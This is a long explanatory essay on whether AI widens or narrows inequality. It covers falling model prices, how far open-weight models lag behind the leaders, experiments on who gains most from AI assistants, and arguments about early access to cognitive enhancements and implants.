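People on a fixed budget still get better models, though sometimes more slowly. On the science questions, scores improved about half as fast when cost was held constant. Budget mattered much less in mathematics, where a model that cost $0.10 to run matched what a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier.

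*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports a similar split in prices per token. Prices halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, but they did not fall steadily for flagship models. However, Du counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million tokens. This excludes leading models sold for less, so flagship prices could hardly fall far.

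Du's more useful evidence is about competition. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its early reasoning model o1, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then offered a comparable model, R1, for $0.55. Much of the original price was evidently profit, or at least not an unavoidable cost of reasoning.

Businesses paid much less per token during 2026. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) describes one price index that fell by 54% between late May and October, to below $1 per million tokens, and another that fell by 48% from its February peak. Price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic caused some of the decline, but so did customers switching to cheaper models and agents rereading stored text at a discount. Because the indexes track the average price businesses paid, the price of the best models may have fallen by less.

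### Will high running costs last?

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that AI's running costs will be a lasting burden. He thinks reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts at many tasks, helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. Developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over all their customers, but long reasoning costs money every time a model answers.

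Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning uses computing inefficiently. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains that he based this view on a chart OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much computing on each answer raised the model's score in competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much on reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, matching the larger gain would take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times as much training.

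Epoch AI agrees that new abilities often start out expensive, but doubts that they stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell by a factor of three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five per year. If a task cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the price to $500 within two years.

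The reply also questions the 10,000-fold estimate. OpenAI's chart had no numbers on its horizontal axes and only a few points, and developers have probably improved their training methods since then.

Epoch AI accepts that prices could start falling more slowly. Companies make cheap models partly by training small ones to imitate large ones, and the small models tend to be less reliable outside the benchmarks researchers use to compare models. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work well as agents.

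The evidence favours Epoch AI's view for any task that stays the same. The same help with calculus, for example, will cost a student less next year than it does now. But Ord's concern still applies to anyone who always wants the newest abilities, because these are expensive when they first appear.

### What could happen to a $100 task

Suppose today's best model does a job for $100. The table applies the yearly rates from *The Price of Progress* to the next two years.

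| | Today | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheapest model as good as today's best | $100 | $10–20 | $1–4 |
| Best model available at the time | $100 | $300–1,800 | $900–32,400 |

These figures simply extend past rates into the future. The top of the second row is hard to believe, because few customers would pay $32,400 for a somewhat better version of something they could have for $4. Companies can also limit the cost, for example by letting a model reason at length only when a question is hard. In 2026, according to an analyst quoted by Phillips, each new generation of models was both more capable and cheaper per token.

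The first row implies a delay for people who can't pay the launch price. If a task costs P at first, its price falls by a factor of f each year, and a person can afford B, the wait in years is

wait = ln(P / B) / ln(f)

Someone who can afford $1 would wait two to three years for the $100 task and four to six years for a $10,000 task, so a price 100 times higher only doubles the wait. Fast price falls therefore help poorer users a lot, even when the launch price is far out of their reach.

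Rising launch prices would lengthen the delay. If the best model's cost tripled every year, the low end of the measured range, each year's new model would take six to eight months longer than the last to become affordable on the same budget. Poorer users would keep getting better models but would fall further behind the newest ones.

### How far behind are the open models?

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, put a rough limit on how long a company can charge a premium for an ability. Once an open model can do the same work, any company with the right computers can sell access to the model, and competition lowers the price, as it does for generic drugs.

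*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the day when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

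The lag for open models shows no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. So far, the rising cost of record-setting models has not left open models further behind.

How far open models lag depends on the skill. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity, where the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Test scores can overstate a model's ability, but open models now do real work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's products successful.

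A model whose weights are free to download can still be expensive to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even if each parameter takes only half a byte, the model needs 1,500 gigabytes of fast memory. A high-end gaming card has about 32 gigabytes, so it would take 47 of them. A suitable data-centre server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a university or a medium-sized company might be able to afford but hardly any household could.

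A household can run a much smaller model, but it is far less capable. One with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer. In *tokens too cheap to meter*, the software developer jyn (2026) expects ordinary computers to run models as good as today's best within three to six years. That is a guess, but a reasonable one given the recent pace of improvement.

Until then, most people will benefit from open models by renting them or by paying less for other models, whose makers must cut prices to compete. Gundlach and colleagues found that open models offered the best value at low and mid-range prices, while proprietary models had the highest scores. The newest open models aren't always cheaper. Moonshot charges as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol.

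### The "token divide"

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, from 2013 to 2017, warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone won't close a growing gap in access to intelligence. An August 2026 essay in Tech Policy Press made a related argument. It compared AI with rural electricity and broadband, and proposed that the federal government guarantee every American a minimum supply of tokens.

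For everyday use, prices don't support this worry. Unlimited text chats are free, and better models have reached free users within months. A year of ChatGPT Plus costs $240, or 0.8% of a $30,000 income. That is a real expense for a poor family, but much less than broadband, and the free plan covers many of the same needs.

The argument is much stronger for heavy use. A year of Pro 500 costs $6,000, which is 20% of a $30,000 income but only 2% of a $300,000 one. A well-paid engineer or an employer could buy the $100 agent job every day, while a poor household could rarely justify it once. Because AI can finish more work with more computing, the gap in how much people use it could matter more than the gap in who has an account. Home broadband was different, since a household with an ordinary connection gained little from one ten times as fast.

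Falling prices don't necessarily close this gap either. Heavy users tend to buy more tokens when prices fall. According to data that Phillips cites, business spending on tokens held steady in August and September 2026 as prices fell, because businesses used more. A poor household gets more computing for its $20 each year, but a rich one that keeps spending 25 times as much still gets about 25 times as much computing. The extra computing probably brings diminishing returns, so the difference in results would be smaller.

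Current prices may also be too low to last. According to a commentary from Loyola University Chicago, token prices are very low compared with what the industry spends on data centres, and the leading companies are making enormous losses. If investors lose patience, companies could cut free plans or show more advertising. Open models limit how far prices could rise, because other companies could keep selling access to them at a small margin. But that protects people who pay by the token better than it protects free users, who depend on someone else covering the cost.

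### Limits that money does not remove

The best model is sometimes not for sale. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Existing Claude models are still available.

A pause like this affects rich and poor customers equally, since neither can buy the new model. It can narrow the gap between them, because cheaper models have time to catch up with the best one on sale. But it widens the gap between the public and people inside the company, who can keep using models that nobody else has. Measures such as Raschka's don't capture this gap because they compare only publicly available models.

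Access also depends on location. OpenAI sells its plans only in certain countries, which in 2025 did not include China or Russia. People in other countries can download an open model, but they need to rent or buy the computers to run it.

Some people have access to a strong model but don't know what it can do. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) describes Americans who use AI as little more than a better search bar, while expert users build software and whole companies with it. As with broadband, a lower price alone would do little for the first group.

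## Do people with less education or income gain as much from AI?

In an experiment in Argentina, an AI assistant helped less educated people more than others and closed about three quarters of the gap between the two groups. Other trials had the opposite result, especially when users had to judge which of the AI's suggestions to follow. Very few studies have measured whether AI changes what people earn.

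### An experiment on education

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 in late 2025 for *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps*. The 520 people in the less educated group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of a university or college course, or had never started one. The other 654 had completed more than half.

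Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to study a short report containing text, a figure and a table, then write a reply that explained the problem and proposed a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report.

An AI model graded the replies, giving two thirds of the mark for content and one third for writing. Its grades agreed closely with those of two economics students who marked a tenth of the replies. After replying, participants answered questions about the same problem without AI. The table gives scores in standard deviations above the average of less educated people who had no assistant.

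| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main task, no assistant | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Main task, with assistant | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Later questions, no assistant earlier | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Later questions, after using the assistant | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Without AI, the average person in the more educated group did better than roughly 71% of the less educated group. With AI, the figure was about 56%. Less educated people with AI scored far higher than more educated people without it.

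Most people with the assistant still fell short of top marks, so the test had no obvious ceiling that pushed the two groups' scores together. But 21% of the more educated group reached the highest score band, compared with 13% of the less educated group, so a harder task might have left a somewhat larger gap.

### Why some of the gap remained

The remaining gap of 0.14 is small enough that chance could explain it. If it is real, one likely cause is that the more educated participants used the assistant better. Participants in both groups sent it about three messages each and asked for help with about 61% of the task's parts, but the more educated ones gave more detailed guidance on how to approach the problem and were more likely to begin with a specific request. Less educated participants were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the assistant's text into their reply unchanged.

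Another possible cause is that a smaller share of the less educated participants used the assistant at all (81%, compared with 86%). The results imply that using it raised a less educated person's score by about 1.8 standard deviations. At that rate, the five-percentage-point difference in use could account for about 0.09 of the remaining 0.14. This estimate is rough because people who didn't use the assistant might have gained less from it than those who did.

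The answers to the later questions suggest that participants had not simply handed the work to the AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant did slightly better on these questions than those who had not. Among people who got a lot of help from the AI, those who spent longer on the task scored 0.73 on the later questions, and those who spent less time scored 0.07. Cruces and colleagues did not randomise how long people spent, so the more interested participants may have both worked longer and remembered more.

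In the experiment, everyone in the AI group had free access, a short tutorial and an assistant that came with the relevant documents. At work, people have to figure out for themselves what information to give the AI, which could favour those with more education.

### Earlier workplace trials

Earlier trials mostly compared people in the same occupation, who tend to have similar schooling. In several of them, the weaker or less experienced workers gained most:

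- Noy and Zhang (2023) gave ChatGPT to some of 444 college-educated professionals for writing tasks. They wrote faster and better, and the weaker writers improved more.
- Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 to 34% more, while the most experienced agents gained little.
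- Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) tested 758 management consultants on tasks that AI could do well. Performance rose by about 43% among the weaker half and 17% among the stronger half.

The customer-support result shows one way this can happen. The company's assistant had learned from the conversations of its most successful agents, so it could pass their methods on to new staff. The best agents gained little because they already worked that way.

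### When stronger performers gained more

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some got free use of a GPT-4 assistant through WhatsApp, and the rest got standard business guides. Owners typically asked the assistant how to motivate staff, expand a shop or raise healthy chickens.

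The AI assistant had no clear effect on average revenue and profit. But according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, it lowered performance by nearly 10% among businesses that had been performing poorly and may have raised it by over 15% among those that had been performing well.

Owners of struggling and successful businesses asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Owners of struggling businesses were especially likely to cut prices and spend more on advertising, changes that can lose money if they don't suit the business. Owners of successful ones found more specific ideas, such as another power source during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. This explanation is less certain than the difference in results because it comes from an exploratory analysis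 of messages and surveys.

Lack of schooling probably wasn't the main reason for the losses, since the median participant had a college degree. Skill at running a business probably mattered more. AI may still help people without that skill start a business. The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) cites a study by Cao and Bhatia (2025) in which AI increased business creation most among founders without management experience.

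Results for programmers conflict. Cui and colleagues found in three trials with 4,867 developers that an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for the less experienced. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) analysed data from more than 160,000 developers and found gains mainly among experienced ones. The trials are better evidence of the tool's effect, because Daniotti's developers chose whether to use AI. But Daniotti's data may better reflect what happens when people have to teach themselves to use it.

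### What decides who gains more

*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers an explanation that fits most of these results. Weaker users gained more when the AI supplied expertise they lacked or gave reliably good answers. They gained less, or lost, when they had to decide which answers to accept. Task difficulty matters because it affects how often the AI is wrong. On a task beyond the AI's ability, the consultants in Dell'Acqua's study were less likely to reach the right answer with AI than without it.

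AI's effect on inequality can also change direction as AI improves. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) models workers who either do each task themselves or delegate it to a machine. In many of the cases it covers, inequality first falls and then rises.

Suppose, for example, that a job consists of drafting and judgement, and that a worker's output is the quality of their drafting multiplied by the quality of their judgement. A stronger worker has a skill of 8 at both, and a weaker worker has a skill of 4 at both. Each lets the AI do the drafting if it drafts better than they do.

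| AI's drafting skill | Stronger worker's output | Weaker worker's output | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 64 | 16 | 48 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 24 | 40 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 64 | 32 | 32 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 128 | 64 | 64 | 2.0 |

At first the AI helps only the weaker worker. Once it drafts better than both workers, their outputs differ only because of their judgement, and each further improvement in drafting helps the worker with better judgement more. If the AI also had better judgement than both workers, and both left the judgement to it, their outputs would be equal. But an employer would then have little reason to pay extra for either worker's skill.

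Good judgement about AI is distinct from education. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which participants studied a technical subject with either an AI model or ordinary materials. Neither their university grades nor their prior knowledge predicted who gained from AI. The people who gained most were good at getting useful answers from the model and checking them, while those who were bad at this gained little or even did worse. Giving people conceptual maps of the subject narrowed the spread of results, so inexpensive aids can reduce some of the disadvantage.

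Practice may also help. Anthropic (2026) reported that people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same kinds of task. These figures may overstate the value of practice, because people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, and Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded.

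How users write also seems to affect the answers they get. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that the education level of Claude's responses tended to match that of the user's messages. This could make answers easier to understand, but it could also give less educated users less sophisticated answers to the same questions.

### When an agent does most of the work

Most of these trials tested chatbots, but people now give AI agents much longer jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use OpenAI's Codex agent. In the first half of 2026, there was a nearly tenfold rise in the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours.

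An agent can supply even more of the skill a beginner lacks, but it leaves the beginner with more output to check. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 professionals at a large technology company who had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave their jobs. They all used the same agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

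The data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute measure. Without guidance, the agent built this measure from the same information it then used to make predictions. The resulting model appeared more than 90% accurate, but it was only reproducing the assumptions used to build the measure.

The 12 participants with less data-science expertise finished more of the assignment than the 8 experts. Half of the novices produced a complete working analysis, compared with a quarter of the experts. But the experts' work scored slightly higher for validity (59% of the available marks, against 50% for the novices), and they understood it much better (51% against 22%). Only two participants, both experts, noticed that their model was circular.

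Even among the eight experts, three scored zero on understanding of their work. One of them had given the whole job to several AI agents and ran out of time to read the results. Across both groups, people who understood their work well finished less than half as much of it as those who did not.

This small study had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show who gained more from the agent. It does show that measuring only how much people finish could make novices look better off than they are, a difference that would become clear if an employer later asked a novice to correct or defend the analysis.

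Agents don't always help experienced staff either. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers* (2026) describes an industrial trial in which an agent did not help developers finish more tasks, work faster or produce better-functioning solutions. Inexperience with agents was a major factor. Code quality was worse with the agent, but the gap shrank between the first and second test days.

### What people use AI for in richer and poorer countries

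People also differ in what they use AI for. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, classified 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. Schoolwork was the most common main purpose in two thirds of the 227 countries and territories in the sample.

The share of people who used the chatbot mainly for schoolwork tended to be larger in poorer countries. Its correlation with national income per person was −0.64, on a scale from −1 to 1. Use for paid work was also somewhat more common in poorer countries (−0.38), while use for leisure was much more common in richer ones (0.69). On the early internet, by contrast, less educated people tended to spend more of their time on social media and entertainment.

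The study included only people who had at least five conversations, and early users in a poor country may be mostly students and professionals, so the result doesn't show that poor people in general use AI more productively. Language also affected who could benefit. In many Asian and African countries, people used English with AI far more than the local share of English speakers would suggest, particularly where AI handled local languages badly. Someone who spoke only one of those languages would have got a worse service at the same price.

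Using AI for schoolwork doesn't necessarily improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) discusses a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 secondary-school students. Those given a basic GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher than other students on practice problems, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. In another trial, with 968 people, participants practised expressing empathy themselves with feedback from AI, and their skills improved by about one standard deviation. Students who get only a free chatbot may therefore benefit less than those whose school supplies a tool designed for teaching.

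### How Korean workers spend the time they save

In South Korea, as in the United States, workers with more education and higher incomes are more likely to use AI at work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports a mid-2025 survey of 5,512 Korean workers, conducted for the country's central bank. After adjustment for occupation, education and other characteristics, income no longer predicted use, but a four-year degree still did.

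Workers who had used AI in the past week said it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of them saved almost no time. Neither education nor income made a clear difference to how much time users saved, but those with 20 years less experience saved about 1.9 percentage points more.

People who saved more time did not produce more. The correlation between time saved and change in output was only 0.008. Some of the saved time went to breaks and other leisure at work, whose share of the working day rose by 1.3 percentage points. Workers who saved time were also more satisfied with their jobs, a benefit that would not appear in their pay. All these figures depend on workers' own estimates, and people often misjudge how much time AI saves them.

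### From better work to better pay

Suppose AI lets an office clerk write reports as well as a graduate does. The clerk earns more only if the employer shares the gain or the clerk can use the new ability to get a better job. If thousands of other clerks can write equally good reports, employers may not need to pay extra for this ability.

The best evidence on pay comes from Denmark, where *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, accountants and programmers, to official earnings records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots earned no more than similar workers who did not, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for those who reported large productivity gains.

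Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, most often to IT support or office work, which don't require formal qualifications. The earnings of the small group who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. AI may have given them skills that would otherwise have required training. But ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs, so AI may not have caused the whole increase.

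The Danish records end in December 2024, before agents could do most of what they do now. Of the randomised trials described here, only the Kenyan one measured anything close to personal earnings, and in that trial the owners of weaker businesses lost money.

Trials that give everyone the same task also miss differences between jobs. Guy Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that a junior lawyer drafts memos while a partner manages clients. AI may improve the junior's memos more than the partner's but still threaten the junior's job, because it can do more of a junior's usual work. In Denmark, employment of young workers has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces that encouraged chatbot use were not responsible for the decline.

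Economists use models to fill some of these gaps. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) uses one to show that AI could reduce inequality by disrupting well-paid jobs or increase it through other channels. Economists can use such a model to explore how the effects might combine, but it can't replace records of what people earned.

*Equalizer or amplifier* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that computers reduced inequality between people of different cognitive ability but increased it between people with different levels of education. If AI has similar effects, it could help weaker performers catch up with others in their occupation while graduates as a group pull further ahead of people without degrees.

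## Would an early lead for the rich last?

Richer people have usually got new technologies first, but philosophers and economists disagree about how much this matters. Some expect any lead to shrink as prices fall. Others think a few years of exclusive access, or always having the newest version, could keep richer people ahead for much longer.

### The case for letting the rich go first

*The Social and Economic Impacts of Cognitive Enhancements* (Sandberg and Savulescu, 2011) argues that enhancement could bring large benefits to individuals and society. Optimists often add that early buyers pay a lot for a product that doesn't work very well, their money helps companies improve it, and everyone else later gets a better version for less. A speaker on Big Think, an educational website, gives the example of mobile phones, saying that the first ones were awful and their wealthy buyers were in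 effect the test subjects.

AI and implants don't need rich individuals to buy them first, even if phones did. Investors have paid for much of the development of AI, and ChatGPT had a free version from the start. With implants, trial volunteers take the early risks, and insurers or public health systems may become the main customers.

Veit (2018), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Threat of Inequality*, stresses that one person's enhancement can benefit others. A scientist who discovers a cure with the help of an enhancer helps patients who have never taken one. Veit also expects access to spread through ordinary markets. If an enhancement raises earnings, banks should be willing to lend people the money for it, as they do for education, and employers may buy it for staff instead of advanced training.

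Loans would help, but they suit high earners better. If an implant cost $50,000, a ten-year loan at 8% would require repayments of about $7,450 a year. Someone earning $150,000 would need a 5% rise in pay to cover them, while someone earning $30,000 would need 25%. If the implant raised everyone's pay by 10%, it would be a good investment for the first person and a bad one for the second, even if both could get the same loan.

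A ban could make access even less equal. Veit expects prices to be higher on a black market than on a legal one, and points out that authorities would struggle to detect many enhancements or decide what to do with people who already had them. Swindells (2014), in *Economic Inequality and Human Enhancement Technology*, adds that a ban would push the trade across borders. But Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, points out that governments already regulate surgeons closely and could forbid them to fit certain implants.

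How well a ban could be enforced probably depends on the product. A ban on implants would be easier to enforce than a ban on pills, because nobody can fit an implant at home. A ban on open-weight AI models would be the hardest to enforce, since people already have copies. But a rich person could fly abroad for an implant, so a ban that worked well within a country might leave implants available only to the rich.

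Swindells accepts the optimists' main premise, that prices would fall a long way once patents expired, as the price of penicillin did. But he argues that by then the rich would have moved on to the next enhancement, and other people would have missed opportunities while they waited. When home computers were expensive, people who couldn't afford one had less chance to learn the programs that employers wanted, and lower prices later did not make up for the jobs they had missed.

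### Advantages that depend on rank

Some benefits of enhancement are positional, meaning that they depend on being ahead of others, as with the fastest connections to stock exchanges. Bostrom and Roache, in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, give the example of height. A taller man may have some social advantages, but if everybody grew three inches, nobody would be better off. Intelligence is only partly positional. It helps people compete for jobs, but it also helps them understand the world and solve problems, and those benefits remain when everyone has more of it.

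Suppose 100 students compete for ten university places, and an AI tutor raises a student's exam score by ten points. If only the 20 richest students have the tutor, they may win most of the places. Once all 100 have it, the ranking returns to roughly what it was, and everyone knows more about the subject. But students who lost places to richer applicants before then don't get them back, so a two-year lag can affect someone's whole career if they apply during it.

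The mixture of benefits makes it hard to predict what an enhancement would be worth if everyone had it. Bostrom and Sandberg cite an estimate that one extra IQ point goes with 2.1% more income for men and 3.6% more for women. Part of that gain presumably comes from beating other candidates to a job. If everyone gained a point, incomes would rise by less than these percentages, unless wider benefits, such as better research, made up the difference.

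AI has already removed one positional advantage in hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short projects. Before language models, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, because tailoring took effort and good workers were more likely to make that effort. After language models arrived, employers were no longer willing to pay considerably more for these workers. Galdin and Silbert then modelled a market in which employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. In this model, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often, than in the market before language models.

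In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what happened when the same website gave some of its workers an AI cover-letter tool. The tool made their letters fit the job posts better, but the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer immediately fell by 52%. Employers relied more on workers' past jobs on the site.

So AI-written letters wouldn't have given anyone a lasting advantage. But talented newcomers with no work history lost a way to prove their ability, and people from richer families may find it easier to build up a work history, for example by taking unpaid work. The link to family wealth is a guess, because neither study measured applicants' family income.

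A positional enhancement can also become hard to refuse. Bostrom and Sandberg mention suggestions that many people would prefer airlines and hospitals whose staff take drugs to stay alert. Workers who didn't want the drugs might then lose out on jobs. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this pressure with literacy, which modern societies more or less force on everyone, and few people see that as a problem. The comparison works less well if the enhancement costs money every month. Governments provide schooling for free, while a low-paid worker might have to buy a subscription just to remain as employable as before.

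A positional advantage lasts until poorer people get the tool or employers and examiners stop rewarding what it produces. With AI, both can happen within months. An implant that improved exam results could give its owners an advantage for much longer, because surgery spreads slowly and examiners can't ask candidates to remove an implant before an exam.

### When a head start compounds

A lead can outlast the lag that caused it if the enhancement makes income grow faster. Suppose two people have the same income, and their incomes would normally grow at the same rate. One of them gets exclusive access to a tool that adds 5% a year to income growth. The other gets it T years later, and from then on their incomes grow at the same rate again. The ratio between them is then

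R = (1 + g)^T

where g is the extra growth, in this case 0.05. The table also shows the result for extra growth of 1%.

| Length of exclusive access | Lasting advantage, 5% extra growth | Lasting advantage, 1% extra growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 10% | 2% |
| 5 years | 28% | 5% |
| 10 years | 63% | 10% |
| 20 years | 165% | 22% |

When growth is 5%, a lead that is ten times as long leaves an advantage about sixteen times as large. In this example, the person who gets the tool later never catches up, even if they use the same tool for the rest of their life.

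If the tool instead gives a one-off 20% increase in income, the first person earns 20% more until the second person gets it. Their incomes are then equal again, whether the lead lasted two years or twenty.

Even a temporary rise in pay can leave a lasting difference in wealth. On a salary of $50,000, an extra 20% for five years adds up to $50,000. Someone who saved all of it and earned 5% a year after inflation would have about $133,000 twenty years later. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), a speech by a governor of the US Federal Reserve, makes the general point that wealth compounds when people reinvest their returns. People who already own assets therefore tend to get further ahead of people who live on wages. A rich person can also save most of a pay rise, which a poor person usually needs for more urgent things.

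The 5% example makes the strong assumptions that the tool keeps adding to growth at the same rate for the whole period, that nobody else has anything similar, and that latecomers never grow faster than the people ahead of them. In practice, latecomers often start with a better version and can copy what earlier users learned by trial and error.

So far, ordinary AI users show no sign of such rapid compounding. At that rate, Danish chatbot users would have earned about 10% more than similar non-users after two years, but Humlum and Vestergaard's data ruled out a difference above 2%. However, those data predate today's agents.

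A compounding lead seems more plausible for companies than for individual workers. Barr describes a scenario in which a few AI firms extend their lead by using their own models to develop the next ones. Companies with access to the best systems would then keep improving faster than those without, and their employees' productivity would grow faster too. Barr also describes another possible scenario, in which competition turns AI into a cheap commodity.

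Researchers could tell a one-off gain from a compounding one by following early and late users for several years after the late ones start. If the gap in earnings closes, the gain was one-off. If it stays the same size or grows, compounding is a likely explanation, though early users may also be more ambitious. The effect of compounding also depends on how long the lead lasts. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best one on sale, and at 5% a year a three-month lead is worth just over 1%. An implant could stay expensive for decades, as cochlear implants have, so even a small effect on growth would matter. It is unknown whether an implant could have such an effect.

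People with a lead might also use it to protect their position. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, by Bostrom and Roache, discusses the geneticist Lee Silver's worry that greatly enhanced people could band together and dominate everyone else. Bostrom and Roache think this is far-fetched. They expect people to choose different enhancements, which would produce a continuous range of abilities instead of two camps, and they note that groups such as the educated and the uneducated already live together without constant conflict.

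That is a reasonable answer to fears of a separate ruling species, but a weaker one to the fear that the rich would entrench their lead in ordinary ways. Educated people don't need to form a united group to vote for policies that suit them or to get their children into good schools.

### When each version is soon out of date

Sparrow's objection would apply even if everybody could eventually afford an enhancement. He imagines enhancements improving as quickly as consumer electronics, so that a device looks clunky after five years and may have stopped working after ten. Each group of newly enhanced people would soon face competition from younger people with better enhancements, in what he calls an "enhanced rat race".

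People may now spend 20 or 30 years at or near their peak ability relative to others. Sparrow suggests that if enhancements quickly became obsolete, this could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, when they would have to work furiously to prepare for the decades ahead. Many would also regret not having waited for the next model, and envy those who did.

He argues that this could happen even if nobody was trying to get ahead. Someone might want a better memory for its own sake, but would still have to compete with people whose memories were better. It might then be rational for each person to get enhanced, given that others will, and for all of them to prefer a world where nobody could.

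The argument depends on whether people can replace older enhancements with newer ones. Sparrow accepts that someone can switch to a newer drug or buy a better exoskeleton. He is less hopeful about brain implants, because surgery can leave scar tissue or damage the nerves that a later device would need. Some implants may also work well only if the brain adapts to them in early childhood, as happens with cochlear implants in children born deaf. An outdated device can leave its owner worse off than if they had never had one. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet. The manufacturer then closes and the implant stops working. The blind people whose artificial retinas lost their manufacturer's support experienced a milder version of this.

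The obvious loser in this account is the early buyer, who is usually rich. Suppose a rich woman gets an implant in 2035 and can't safely replace it, while a poorer man can afford each version five years after it appears. If he waited until 2045, he could buy the 2040 version. He would have gone without an implant for ten years, but his would then be better than hers.

If surgeons could replace the implant safely, the rich woman would buy the new version every few years and stay five years ahead of him. Making implants easier to replace would reduce the gap between age groups that worries Sparrow, but it could increase the gap between rich and poor. Public funding for a single operation wouldn't solve this. As Sparrow notes, a government that wanted to keep everyone near the state of the art would have to pay for new enhancements for the whole population every few years.

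A gap of this kind lasts but doesn't have to grow. If each year's best version makes people 5% more productive than the previous year's, and poorer people are always a year behind, they will always be about 5% less productive than richer people. If they are seven years behind, as poor Americans are with smartphones, they will be about 29% less productive. The gap grows only if the lag gets longer or the technology starts to improve faster. Unlike the gap in the compounding example, it disappears as soon as poorer people get the current version.

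Implants could be less of a problem than Sparrow fears, for two reasons. First, progress may be slow. Sparrow concedes that people might accept the result if each improvement took decades, because older workers already lose ground gradually to younger ones. Second, manufacturers can put much of the technology outside the body. Cochlear implant users can get a new external sound processor without another operation, and software updates can improve a brain implant's decoder.

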